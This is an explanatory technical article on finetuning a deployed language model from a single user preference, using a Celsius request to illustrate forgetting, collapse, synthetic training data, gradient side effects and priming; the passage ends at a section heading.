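# Updating a deployed language model from a single user message or preference: collapse and forgetting when the training data are few and narrow

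## What it means to update a model from one message

Updating a deployed language model from a single user message means changing the model itself so that it follows one person's correction or preference in later conversations. A language model is a neural network that predicts text using numbers called weights, often billions of them. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of writing, and normally leave them unchanged once people are using it.

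A deployed model can follow a correction while the correction is still in the text it is reading, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the adjustment disappears once the feedback is out of view. An update, meaning any change to the weights that teaches a deployed model something new, would make the adjustment last. Developers usually finetune a model (train it further after its main training) on a sizeable dataset, but a user's message supplies only one example. Finetuning on so little data can teach the model the correction but damage much of its other behavior.

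### How training changes the weights

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. In supervised finetuning (SFT), a developer supplies a prompt x and a target answer made of tokens y₁ to y_T, and measures how badly the model predicts that answer:

L(θ) = −(1/T) · Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁; θ)

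Here θ stands for the weights and L for the loss. A target token adds about 3.9 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.02 and about 0.7 if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, so the loss falls as the target becomes more probable.

The gradient of the loss, ∇L, gives for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights θ a little in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing θ with θ − η∇L, where η is the learning rate. The model learns almost nothing if η is too small, but too large a value moves the weights beyond the region where the gradient closely approximates the change in loss.

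No single learning rate is safe for every model. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) trained all the weights of a 1.3-billion-parameter model and found that rates above 0.000005 left it worse than at the start, both on the new material and on old abilities. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) used 0.00003, six times as much, on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, after a short trial to find a workable value. The experiments also differed in batch size, the number of examples whose losses are averaged before each training step. Lin and colleagues used 64 sequences per batch, while O'Neill and colleagues used one.

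Full finetuning can change every weight. The common alternative, which needs fewer resources, comes from *LoRA* (2021), short for "low-rank adaptation". Most of a model's weights are in large matrices. LoRA freezes such a matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so the layer uses W + BA. If W has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns, where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training adjusts only A and B, which together form the LoRA adapter. This reduces the number of trained values from d·k to r·(d + k) (*Bayesian-LoRA*, 2026). After training, a developer can add BA into W so that the model runs no slower than before.

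In the model Lin and colleagues used, one of the feedforward matrices is 2,048 by 8,192, so it has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-32 adapter for that matrix has 32 × (2,048 + 8,192) = 327,680 weights, about 2% as many. A rank-256 adapter, the largest they tried, has about 16% as many.

However, training only a few values does not guarantee a narrow effect. The product BA has the same dimensions as W, and Chaudhry (2026) points out in *Non-Interfering Weight Fields* that an ordinary LoRA adapter applies the same change to the weights for every input. An adapter trained on conversations about the weather therefore also changes the weights used to answer a question about tax law.

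### A request about temperatures

Suppose a user writes, "Please give temperatures in Celsius from now on." This is a convenient test case because the request is easy to understand and compliance is easy to check. After a good update, the model would tell this user in a new conversation that tomorrow's high is 18 °C, and would give an oven setting as 180 °C where it used to give 350 °F. It would not convert a Fahrenheit figure in a quotation from an American novel or rewrite a program that reads a Fahrenheit sensor. Its French, its arithmetic and the way it explains mortgages would stay the same.

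*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studies one-sentence feedback of this sort, such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." It divides prompts into those the feedback applies to (in scope), those that only resemble them (near scope) and unrelated prompts (out of scope). For the temperature request, the three groups are as follows.

| Prompt | Scope | Effect of a good update |
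|---|---|---|
| How warm will it be in Chicago tomorrow? | In | Answer in Celsius |
| How hot should the oven be for roast potatoes? | In | Answer in Celsius |
| Who wrote *Fahrenheit 451*? | Near | None |
| Fix the bug in this function, which takes Fahrenheit readings. | Near | None |
| How does a mortgage work? | Out | None |

A crude update is likely to show first on the near-scope prompts, because they share words with the request. With the earlier methods that Stephan and colleagues tested, models that followed feedback better where it applied also changed their behavior more where it did not apply.

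Researchers who edit single facts in models use a related set of tests. *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties: reliability (the edit worked), generalization (it holds for rewordings), locality (unrelated knowledge is intact) and portability (the model can reason with what it learned). Portability is easy to overlook in the Celsius case because a model can print "°C" after its numbers while still treating 32 degrees as the freezing point.

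The message leaves unclear whether the user wants a chemistry problem to stay in kelvin. Li and colleagues distinguish refinements from corrections by asking whether every valid answer to the original question must have the property that the feedback mentions. A forecast in Fahrenheit is still valid, so the request for Celsius is a refinement. If the user had added "and Chicago is in Illinois, not Indiana", that part would be a correction and would apply to all users. Li and colleagues warn that a refinement that becomes default behavior can spread to contexts that the feedback does not support. The words "from now on" ask for a lasting change, but they come from one person, and whether other users should ever see the effect depends on where the system stores what it has learned.

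### Why one message is harder than a corpus

Lin and colleagues write that personalization and learning from individual feedback give the model data that are "both small and narrow in domain", such as a user preference from a single message. They write that continued gradient steps on such data make the model more likely to collapse and to forget general abilities.

Training a model on a set of sentences about Celsius can damage its French, because any change to the weights that makes those sentences more probable lowers the loss, whatever else it does. During the model's original training, each batch mixes recipes, court rulings, French, Python and much else in shuffled order. A step that improved the model's handling of temperatures but worsened its French would raise the loss on the French passages in that batch or a nearby one, and their gradients would push the weights back. Rewording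 the user's request to fill a larger batch doesn't provide this correction, because it adds examples without adding subjects.

A second experiment by Lin and colleagues gives some support to this account. They trained the model on Wikipedia documents split into 1,824 chunks of roughly a paragraph each, still using one chunk at a time but filling each batch with varied synthetic rewritings of it. With both full finetuning and LoRA, the model learned much better than it had from single facts. The researchers attributed this to the material being more diverse and closer to shuffled training data. The model still forgot under both methods. The comparison is only suggestive, because a paragraph also holds more information than a one-line fact.

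Shuffling requires other data to mix with the message, but a user who asks for Celsius expects it in the next conversation. A system that updates immediately has to train on the message before related messages from other people arrive.

In ordinary finetuning, a developer holds back part of the data as a validation set and uses the loss on it to choose the learning rate and when to stop training. A single message leaves no data to hold back. The developer can have another model generate test prompts, much as Stephan and colleagues used GPT-4 to generate training prompts, but these check the update against that model's guess at what the user meant. Benchmarks unrelated to the update can reveal damage, but they don't show whether the model correctly applies the message to recipes and leaves quotations alone. Yang and colleagues also judged it impractical to run a range of benchmarks after every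 edit.

Lin and colleagues offer their remark about preferences as motivation, not as a finding. In the experiment that follows, they taught a 1.3-billion-parameter model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence. A grader can check whether the model learned a fact by looking up the correct answer. Learning a preference also requires learning when it applies, which the experiment did not measure.

### Forgetting and collapse

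Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier knowledge or skill through training on something new. Chaudhry traces its description to work on small neural networks in 1989, and gives the modern example of a team that improves a deployed model's mathematics by finetuning it, then finds that it has become slightly worse at creative writing and programming. Old and new abilities share the same weights, so a training step that improves one can disturb the others. A step can also leave an unrelated answer unchanged or happen to improve it, so Chaudhry goes too far in calling the degradation inevitable. The amount of forgetting varies widely with the training data. When O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on twenty invented facts, one after another, it could afterwards answer 1% of the questions about the earlier facts if they had trained each fact as a repeated statement, and 46% if they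 had used varied examples.

Collapse is a sharp fall in performance across unrelated tasks, often with repetitive or meaningless output. Yang and colleagues used the term this way after finding that changing a single fact could reduce a model to nearly random guessing on standard tests. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token on ordinary text, as a warning sign. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. They treated models with a perplexity above 1,000 as collapsed.

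In the Celsius case, forgetting might mean that the model gives temperatures correctly but makes new mistakes in French. A collapsed model might answer every question with a string of degree signs. The user would notice the collapse immediately, but the mistakes in French could go unseen for months if nobody tested for them. Both kinds of damage can occur in one experiment. O'Neill and colleagues compared sixteen training set-ups and had to exclude one because its output became repetitive, while the other fifteen kept differing amounts of what they had learned. No agreed threshold separates severe forgetting from mild collapse.

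"Model collapse" most often refers to a different problem, the decay of models that developers train, generation after generation, on text written by earlier models. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications on that subject, including growing error on real data, the disappearance of rare cases and shrinking variety of output. They argue that the most alarming predictions assume developers discard all real data at each generation, which they consider unrealistic. This debate is about training new models on web-scale data and has little bearing on whether a handful of gradient steps will break an existing one.

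The term can also mean a loss of variety in what a single model writes. *Attributing Model Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, a manuscript presented by the research group EleutherAI, examines how the stages of finetuning affect this variety, and cites the common observation that ChatGPT seems to tell only a handful of jokes. A model with this limitation may still be good at other tasks, such as chemistry, whereas a model that has collapsed in Yang and colleagues' sense is not good at any task.

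### Why change the weights at all

There is little reason to update the weights for the Celsius request alone. The system can save the sentence and place it in the prompt of every later conversation, which adds only eight words and leaves the weights unchanged.

The case for training is that such notes work less well as they accumulate. Stephan and colleagues observe that the system must process them again with every query, that long prompts are expensive, and that the model finds it harder to tell which notes apply. Even with a single instruction in the prompt, the model tended to apply it where it was irrelevant. Dorovatas, Schwerin and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Memory is the Key to Continual Learning Agents*, add that performance declines as contexts grow, and that a model with frozen weights cannot adapt to deeper shifts in its data or in what its users need. Lin and colleagues note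 that looking up stored text is a natural solution for facts, but that it is unclear what a system should look up to get better at programming.

People who sell weight updates claim a larger advantage. Jessy Lin, the first author of that study, has since co-founded Engram, which trains adapters for individual teams. Her co-founder Dan Biderman said in *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview published by the venture firm Sequoia Capital, that a model trained on a team's documents can need a hundred times fewer tokens than one that has to reread them. He gave no measurements, and his figure is for years of company records, not one sentence about temperatures.

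Dorovatas and colleagues propose using both mechanisms. Their system stores new information outside the weights, where it is available immediately, and trains the accumulated material into the model only at intervals. The user gets Celsius in the next conversation, and the system has many messages to mix by the time it updates the weights.

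## Making a training batch out of one message

To train a model on a single message, a developer first restates the message as text the model can learn to predict. Lin and colleagues did this with trivia questions. For example, they combined "What was the name of the cat in Rising Damp?" with its answer to make the statement that a cat named Vienna appeared in the series. A language model then reworded the statement until there were enough versions to fill a batch of 64. Filling a batch this way because there is no other data is called paraphrase padding.

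In machine learning, "padding" more often means the meaningless tokens that software adds to short texts so that every sequence in a batch has the same length. "Filler" is a clearer name. Lin and colleagues used both kinds of padding. Each batch contained 64 rewordings of one fact, each in its own sequence and extended with filler to 64 tokens.

### Why each rewording has its own sequence

The sentence about Vienna has roughly 14 tokens, so filler takes up about 50 of its 64 positions and wastes most of the computation. Developers often avoid this by packing several short texts into one sequence. 64 sentences of 14 tokens would then fit into 14 sequences.

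Lin and colleagues did not pack their rewordings into one sequence, because a model predicts each token from everything earlier in the same sequence. Once the first sentence has named Vienna, the model can copy the name into the second without having learned it. A token that the model can copy produces almost no learning. The model computes a score for each possible token and converts the scores to probabilities. If p is the probability of the correct token, the derivative of the loss, −log p, with respect to that token's score is p − 1. This derivative is −0.98 when the model gives "Vienna" a probability of 0.02, but −0.01 when the name appears earlier in the sequence and the probability is 0.99.

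Lin and colleagues gave this reason without testing it, but Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025), in *New News*, ran a closely related experiment. They wrote 75 fictional but plausible news items and had Qwen2.5 models generate paraphrases, implications, and questions and answers about each one. They then trained the models on this material, either by itself or with the news item placed earlier in the same conversation. When the news item was included, the models learned almost nothing. This held for every model size and every kind of generated text they tried.

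Given this result, the training text for the Celsius request has to leave out the request and still have the answer in Celsius. If a system trained on the whole conversation, with the user's request at the top and the corrected answers below, the request would already make "°C" easy to predict, so training on the answers would do little to change the weights.

If the loss counted all 64 positions, about 50 of its terms would reward the model for predicting filler, so training software normally leaves the filler positions out. Lin and colleagues had another reason to mask them. Their method adds a large table of trainable memory slots to the model and updates only the slots that a batch uses unusually often. Filler positions use slots too, so if they were counted, the update could have gone to slots that have nothing to do with the cat.

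### What repetition fails to teach

The case for rewording goes back at least to *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023). Ovadia, Brief and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on Wikipedia text about recent events in the United States. Llama 2 answered 35.3% of multiple-choice questions correctly before training and 21.9% after training on the original text, worse than guessing among four options. With ten GPT-4 paraphrases of each passage added, it reached 39.2%. The other two models gained a little from the original text and more from the paraphrases. For all three, accuracy rose steadily with the number of paraphrases.

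A multiple-choice test of this kind gives little sign of whether the model can use the fact for anything else. O'Neill and colleagues designed their experiment to find out. They had Claude Sonnet 5 invent facts, most of which conflict with what a model already knows, and write five types of question about each. One fact was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. The questions about it were along these lines:

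| Type | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | How does Zorvathine change between solid and liquid? | It turns liquid when colder than −10 °C |
| Paraphrase | What happens to it below −10 °C? | It melts |
| Application | How would you turn a solid piece into liquid? | Cool it below −10 °C |
| Composition | Could a Zorvathine vessel hold liquid nitrogen and stay solid? | No, the cold would melt it |
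| Counterfactual | How does cooling affect it, compared with an ordinary metal? | It melts |

The researchers graded every answer both strictly and leniently. Strict grading required the conclusion that the question asked for, while lenient grading also accepted an answer that only stated the fact. For the question about liquid nitrogen, "Zorvathine melts below −10 °C" passes lenient grading but fails strict grading. The difference between the two scores shows how often a model can state a fact but not use it.

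They compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statement training used the same sentence in two fixed formats. Varied example training used 24 generated examples per fact: rewordings, questions with answers, consequences in concrete situations, and contrasts with the common knowledge that the fact contradicts. The main model was Qwen3-4B, with a new rank-16 LoRA adapter for each fact. Because the batch size was one, the 24 examples produced 24 gradient steps, whereas Lin and colleagues used all 64 rewordings in a single step.

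Without training, the model answered 4% of the questions correctly under lenient grading, and 91% with the fact in its prompt. Lenient accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict accuracy after repeated statement training, and 3 to 4 points higher after varied example training. The pattern was the same with LoRA on the 4-billion- and 8-billion-parameter models and with full finetuning of the 4-billion-parameter model. Strict accuracy on the application, composition and counterfactual questions was also higher after varied training, so the smaller gap was not due to the model failing under both kinds of grading.

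When the researchers extended repeated statement training from 24 steps to 192, the model still did well on recall and paraphrase questions but did not consistently improve on the other three types. This control was a single training run.

The varied examples might also have had an unfair advantage, since a worked consequence resembles an application question. To check this, O'Neill and colleagues trained on 24 different recall and restatement prompts, with no worked consequences. Across 32 facts and three random seeds, the gap fell from 27.4 points to 5.4. Most of the benefit therefore came from training on the fact in many forms and did not require worked consequences.

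Two things limit how far this result carries over to a user's message. Repetition also changed the weights more than variety did, so part of the difference may come from the size of the update. The facts were also invented and mostly false in the real world, whereas a request for Celsius goes against a habit but contradicts no fact. Preferences still have a natural counterpart to the accuracy gap, in which a model can report that the user wants Celsius but then tells them to set the oven to 350 °F.

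### What questions, consequences and contrasts add

A rewording changes the words around a fact but usually keeps the same situation, in which somebody states the fact, and users seldom ask a model to recite their preferences. A question-and-answer item trains the model to produce the information in response to a prompt, as it will have to do later. A consequence adds text that the message never contained, such as an oven setting of 180 °C. A contrast shows what the new information changes and, if the item is well chosen, where it stops applying.

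Park and colleagues compared training on paraphrases of a news item, on its implications, and on questions and answers about it. The question-and-answer method, which they call Self-QA, worked best. A model writes questions about the news item, then answers each one in a separate conversation where it can see the news. The training data include the questions and answers but not the news. For mathematics and coding items, Self-QA brought the larger models close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. It used 1,024 generated conversations per news item.

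In a 14-billion-parameter run that Park and colleagues examined closely, paraphrases were ineffective. This is hard to reconcile with O'Neill and colleagues' second control, where recall and restatement prompts were enough to close most of the gap. The results may differ because O'Neill and colleagues varied the prompts, while Park and colleagues put their paraphrases after stock requests for more information about the topic. If so, varying what the user asks may matter more than varying how the model words its reply. This is a guess, because the two studies also differ in their models, facts and tests.

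Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, used somewhat more material, 117 news articles newer than Llama 2's training data. One method asked a model for plain paraphrases. Another used four prompts, which asked for a version simple enough for a toddler, a Wikipedia-style version, a terse and difficult version, and a set of questions and answers. The researchers generated up to 40 variations with each method. Accuracy on questions about the news rose with the number of variations and was higher with the four prompts than with plain paraphrasing.

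The question-and-answer prompt seems to account for most of the benefit that Abonizio and colleagues attribute to the diversity of their prompts. When they left it out, the other three prompts did about as well as plain paraphrasing. Some of this difference could be an artifact, since GPT-4o wrote the test questions as well as much of the training data. When Llama 2 wrote the training data, leaving out the question-and-answer prompt hurt performance less.

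They also tracked seven control datasets, which test general abilities such as common-sense reasoning and elementary science. Average accuracy on these rose at first, possibly because the scoring method favors models with less chat training, then tended to fall as the researchers added variations, even though the model learned more about the news. Accuracy stayed roughly level with plain paraphrasing, but that method also produced the least text. These results came from training on 117 articles about different events, which are far more varied than 64 versions of one request.

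The strongest results for generated variety come from Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, the method behind the synthetic rewritings in Lin and colleagues' document experiment. A model reads a document and proposes ways to study it, such as putting events on a timeline or linking a new fact to an old one. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on Wikipedia documents and tested it on 3,449 obscure questions about them:

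| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.4% |
| Documents repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% when it could see the right document, so Active Reading roughly matched having the text at hand. The researchers think it did well because its texts were more diverse, overlapping less with one another in wording. Active Reading did not include more of the answers, since the generated questions and answers covered slightly more of them. Paraphrasing stopped helping early, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a document.

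An eight-word request can be reworded in far fewer ways than a Wikipedia article. The experiment was also much larger than a single-message update, with about 4 billion generated words per method, and 10% of the training mix was ordinary pretraining text, included to prevent damage to the model. It shows which kinds of text a model learns from best when there is plenty to write about, but not how they would affect a model trained on one message alone.

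There is no agreed number of variations. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) cites earlier experiments by Allen-Zhu and Li in which five were enough, but it generates 200 to 300 short documents for each invented entity in each language.

Some researchers have tried to get the effect of rewording without writing more text. *Latent Paraphrasing* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) trains small modules that add noise to a model's early layers, so that one sentence produces internal signals resembling those of its paraphrases. A learned mask limits the noise on important words such as names. On one set of questions, F1, which measures overlap with the correct answers, was 76.1 after ordinary finetuning, 80.5 with written paraphrases and 84.5 with the noise. On another set, paraphrases did slightly better than the noise. *KItCAT* (2026) more simply corrupts random tokens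 in the input, and its accuracy was highest when it combined corruption with paraphrases. Either method would reduce the amount of text a deployed system has to write, but adding noise to "Please give temperatures in Celsius" cannot produce new examples of the preference being applied, such as a recipe that gives the oven setting in Celsius.

### Who writes the examples

A model can often write the training data for its own update. Abonizio and colleagues found no significant difference between plain paraphrases from GPT-4o and those from Llama 2, the much weaker model they were training. With Active Reading, an 8-billion-parameter model did slightly better when trained on its own text than on text from a 70-billion-parameter model (66.3% against 62.3%).

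In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write better training data. The model reads a passage and lists several of its implications. Each implication becomes a separate training sequence for a LoRA adapter, and the updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers reinforced the lists that led to the best answers. The method raised accuracy from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's lists worked better than ones from GPT-4.1.

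The reward requires questions with known answers, which a user's message doesn't include. A developer would have to train the generator in advance on other material and hope that the skill transfers to preferences. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) uses a frozen generator, already trained with Zweiger and colleagues' method, for factual passages. It splits the generator's output into at most 30 sequences and adds the original passage as one more.

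That generator is prompted to produce implications derived "directly or indirectly" from the text. Indirect implications are useful when the text is an encyclopedia passage, because they connect facts, but when it is a user's request they are guesses about the user.

### Six items for the Celsius request

A small batch for the request might contain the items below. None repeats a prompt from the earlier table of in-scope and near-scope questions, so those prompts can still serve as a test.

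| Kind | Prompt | Target answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which unit do I want for temperatures? | Celsius. |
| Use in weather | What are July afternoons like in Madrid? | Hot and dry, with highs around 33 °C. |
| Use in cooking | How do I bake scones? | Bake them at 220 °C for about 12 minutes. |
| Consequence | Tonight's low is 34 °F. Should I cover my seedlings? | Yes. That is about 1 °C, so frost could form. |
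| Contrast | Fix the spelling: "The thermometer red 90 °F." | "The thermometer read 90 °F." |
| Contrast | How far is Boston from New York? | About 215 miles by road. |

Only the first item is about the preference itself. The next two show the model following it on different subjects, and the one about seedlings requires it to know the freezing point in Celsius. In the spelling item, the Fahrenheit figure is part of the user's own text, so it stays. The last item is included because a model that learns to use Celsius could easily start using kilometers too. The target for that item is the answer the model would have given anyway.

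To produce many such items, a developer could borrow the first half of Stephan and colleagues' method. They had GPT-4 list categories of prompts where a piece of feedback might apply, then write prompts within each category. This varies the subjects of the examples, whereas a request for 64 rewordings would vary only the phrasing. GPT-4 also wrote near-scope prompts for each category. For example, when the feedback asked for bare code in reply to specific Python questions, one near-scope prompt asked about good C++ libraries for trees. The original model answered the near-scope prompts, so training on those items taught it to keep responding to such prompts as it had before.

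Generated items can also add things that nobody said, even when the source is a simple fact. One of Lin and colleagues' paraphrases calls the cat Vienna "a beloved part of Rising Damp", though the source statement didn't mention affection for her. Another turns the fact that Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open into "Walter Hagen's British Open win was a historic moment for US golfers." That sentence adds a judgment and omits the fact needed to answer the test question. *EmbGen* (2026) warns more generally that synthetic training data can become repetitive and inaccurate without careful constraints and filtering.

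With a preference, the additions are harder to spot because they sound reasonable. Asked for implications of the Celsius request, a model might write:

- The user prefers metric units.
- The user lives outside the United States.
- The user finds Fahrenheit confusing.
- Fahrenheit figures in documents should be converted to Celsius.

The user said none of this, and an American chemist could have sent the same message. The first line would turn miles into kilometers, the second could change the model's spelling and its assumptions about prices or holidays, and the last would rewrite the quotation from the novel. Training gives these lines as much weight as the user's own words. If eight of 64 equally long items mention metric units, an eighth of the loss trains the model toward a preference that it generated and the user never stated.

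A developer can filter the items by dropping any that the user could disagree with and still have meant the message. This removes all four lines above. Some items are harder to judge, such as a chemistry problem with its answer in kelvin. Writing a target for that problem requires deciding what the user meant, so it is safer to leave it out or ask the user.

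## How repeated steps on one example change answers to other questions

A gradient step on the Celsius batch changes weights that the model also uses for novels, mortgages and French. A short calculation gives a good estimate of how one small step changes any other answer.

### The effect of one gradient step

Let g be the gradient of log p(y | x), the log-probability of the target answer y to the training prompt x. The loss on this example is −log p(y | x), so a gradient step adds ηg to the weights. Now take another prompt x′ and any answer to it, y′, and let g′ be the gradient of log p(y′ | x′). A small change in the weights alters this log-probability by about the dot product of g′ with the change, so

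Δ log p(y′ | x′) ≈ η · (g′ · g)

Averaging the loss over T tokens, as SFT usually does, divides the effect by T. The dot product is the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on y also makes y′ more probable. If they are at right angles, the probability of y′ hardly changes, and if they point in opposing directions, it falls. This is true whether or not y′ is a good answer.

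Suppose a toy model chooses only between "°C" and "°F". Two numbers describe each prompt, (1, 0) for a weather question and (0.6, 0.8) for a quotation from an American novel. The model multiplies each number by its own weight and adds the results to get the log-odds of "°C". It starts with a 2% probability of "°C" for both prompts, and a developer trains it on the weather question alone with η = 1.

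| Gradient steps | "°C" for the weather question | "°C" for the quotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 5.2% | 3.5% |
| 5 | 56.1% | 19.6% |
| 10 | 84.3% | 36.7% |

For the first step, each gradient has length 0.98 and the cosine between them is 0.6, so the formula predicts that the quotation's log-probability will rise by 0.98 × 0.6 × 0.98 = 0.576. The exact rise is 0.572. For a prompt with the description (0, 1), the model's answer probabilities would not change.

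These three factors correspond to the ones that *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) uses to analyze a training step in any neural network. One is the gap between the model's prediction and the training target, which drives the update. Another is the similarity of the two prompts, measured by how the weights affect the model's output on each. The last adjusts for what the model already predicts on the other prompt. With a full vocabulary, the similarity and the adjustment are matrices and the gap is a vector, but they multiply in the same way. In the toy model, the gap falls from 0.98 to 0.16 over the ten steps, so both learning and the growth of the side effect slow down.

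Ren demonstrates the effect with a network that classifies handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 also raised the probability of the label "4" for an image of a 9, but had almost no effect on an image of a 0. The ranking of which digits most affected one another stayed fairly stable for most of training, so these small effects could accumulate.

The approximation fails when the step is too large. With η = 10, the formula predicts that a single step will raise the quotation's log-probability by 5.76, which would put its probability above 6, although a probability can't exceed 1. The actual probability after the step is 0.88. The error in one step grows with η², so halving the learning rate cuts it to about a quarter. Ren argues that developers can ignore this error when the learning rate is small and the gradients stay bounded, but notes that such higher-order effects can become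 important over a long run. The gradients also change as the weights change, so a developer can't predict the result of 64 steps by multiplying the initial dot product by 64.

The formula still holds for longer answers, because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, but every token in the training answer can affect every token in the other one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) avoids this complication by considering only the first token of each answer.

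Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, use the same analysis to explain why finetuning can make some false answers more likely. Their explanation, which they call hypothetical, is that training on the answer to question B also makes its phrases and facts more likely in reply to question A. After many examples that end in "°C", for instance, a model might say that a right angle measures 90 °C. Their framework also covers training that makes an answer less likely, which can lower the probability of the preferred answer too.

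### Why a batch of paraphrases moves the weights further

A batch step uses the average of its examples' gradients, and the length of that average depends on how well they agree. Suppose a batch has N gradients of length 1, and every pair has cosine c. The squared length of their sum contains N dot products of a gradient with itself, each equal to 1, and N(N − 1) dot products between different gradients, each equal to c. Dividing by N² and taking the square root gives the length of the average:

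√((1 + (N − 1)c) / N)

With 64 examples, this is about 0.95 if c is 0.9 and about 0.25 if c is 0.05. These cosines are illustrative, not measured, but c should be much closer to 0.9 for paraphrases of one request and much closer to 0.05 for a mixture of recipes, French and Python. At the same learning rate, the paraphrases would move the weights almost four times as far as the mixture.

That extra distance helps the model learn the request, but it also allows larger changes to other answers. To first order, a batch changes another answer's log-probability by the learning rate η times the dot product of that answer's gradient with the batch's average gradient. If the answer's gradient has length 1, the change can be at most 0.95η with the paraphrases and 0.25η with the varied batch. A developer could compensate by using a quarter of the learning rate, but the next batch of paraphrases would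 move the weights in almost the same direction again.

This comparison assumes plain gradient descent. Most language-model training uses Adam, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and moves the weight by about η · m/√v. On the first step, m/√v is 1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient, so the length of the batch's average gradient has almost no effect on the size of the step.

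In later steps, Adam keeps moving a weight by about η each time if its gradient stays the same from batch to batch. If the gradient varies randomly around zero, the typical movement settles at about 0.23η per step with the usual setting for m, which keeps 90% of the old average at each step. Repeating one request can therefore still move the weights much further than training on varied data, because successive batches give similar gradients.

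Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, suggested that this kind of consistency is one reason language models memorize so quickly. When they finetuned a model on multiple-choice science questions, the training loss dropped suddenly at the start of each new pass through the data, first from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to below 0.2. In another run, they varied the learning rate during each pass. The model later did best on the batches it had first seen at a high rate, which suggests it had memorized them after one exposure.

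Howard and Whitaker wrote that Adam's steps could become very large under these conditions, although a perfectly steady gradient brings them only to about η. They also guessed that paraphrasing might add little, since the model would get the same information. Ovadia and colleagues and O'Neill and colleagues later found in experiments that paraphrasing does help.

### Priming

Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, measured how training on a single text affects a model's other answers. They had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 1,320 short texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords naming colors, places, jobs and foods. The texts ranged from true facts to randomly shuffled words. They trained on each text in a separate run, where it replaced one of the eight examples in each of 20 to 40 consecutive minibatches (small training batches). The other seven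 examples came from an ordinary finetuning dataset or from Wikipedia.

One text made odd claims about hurricanes and ended by associating joy with the color vermilion. After learning it, the model also used "vermilion" for the color of sand and human skin, and wrote that polluted water is "often a muddy brown, but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this priming. Their priming score compares the keyword's probability before and after training, averaged over a set of unrelated prompts on the same theme:

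priming score = average of p_after(keyword | prompt) / p_before(keyword | prompt)

The logarithm of each ratio is the change in log-probability, summed over the whole run, that the influence formula estimates. A high score does not always mean visible damage, since a keyword whose probability rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand scores 100 but would still rarely appear. The vermilion answers show that some changes were large enough to alter what the model wrote.

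Of the measurements Sun and colleagues took before training, the keyword's probability in its text best predicted priming. Keywords with a probability below about 0.001 caused priming, while more predictable ones caused very little. The pattern held for PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. It was clear after three presentations of a text, even with 19 ordinary minibatches between consecutive presentations. Mixing in other data did not prevent priming, probably because little of that data concerned the color of sand or water.

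The influence formula does not explain the threshold by itself. The gap between prediction and target is 0.9 for a keyword with probability 0.1 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001, so the first update is nearly the same size for both. But to reach a probability of one half, the rarer keyword's log-odds must rise by 11.5, compared with 2.2 for the more common one.

If this distance were the whole explanation, priming should grow as the model memorizes the text. Sun and colleagues found that over the first five gradient steps, priming grew with memorization in PaLM 2 but not in Llama or Gemma. They write that they still don't understand the mechanism.

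They found two ways to reduce priming while the model still learned the text:

- **Stepping stones.** A model rewrites the text with intermediate descriptions that lead up to the surprising keyword, which makes the keyword easier to predict. Sun and colleagues tried this on the 48 texts that caused the most priming. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM 2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama. In PaLM 2 it worked better than simple rewrites or added logical consequences.
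- **Discarding the largest changes.** The developer cancels the 8% of weight changes that are largest and keeps the rest. This reduced the median priming score in PaLM 2 by 96% and did not worsen its predictions on Wikipedia. Canceling only 4% had a mild effect.

The second result is surprising because earlier work had found that the largest changes account for most of what a model learns. Sun and colleagues confirmed that keeping only the top 15% preserved the learning, but this also preserved the priming. The smaller changes were evidently enough for the model to learn the text, and they affected its answers to other prompts less.

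The threshold suggests a modest risk for the Celsius request, because "°C" is rarely a very surprising token after a number. A user who wanted temperatures in Réaumur, an obsolete scale, would be asking for a much less probable word. Stepping stones could help in that case, such as first mentioning a historical scale on which water boils at 80 degrees. When Sun and colleagues placed each text in the prompt instead of training on it, the relationship between a keyword's probability and priming was much weaker, so the threshold may not apply to a request stored as a note.

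### A few large steps or many small ones

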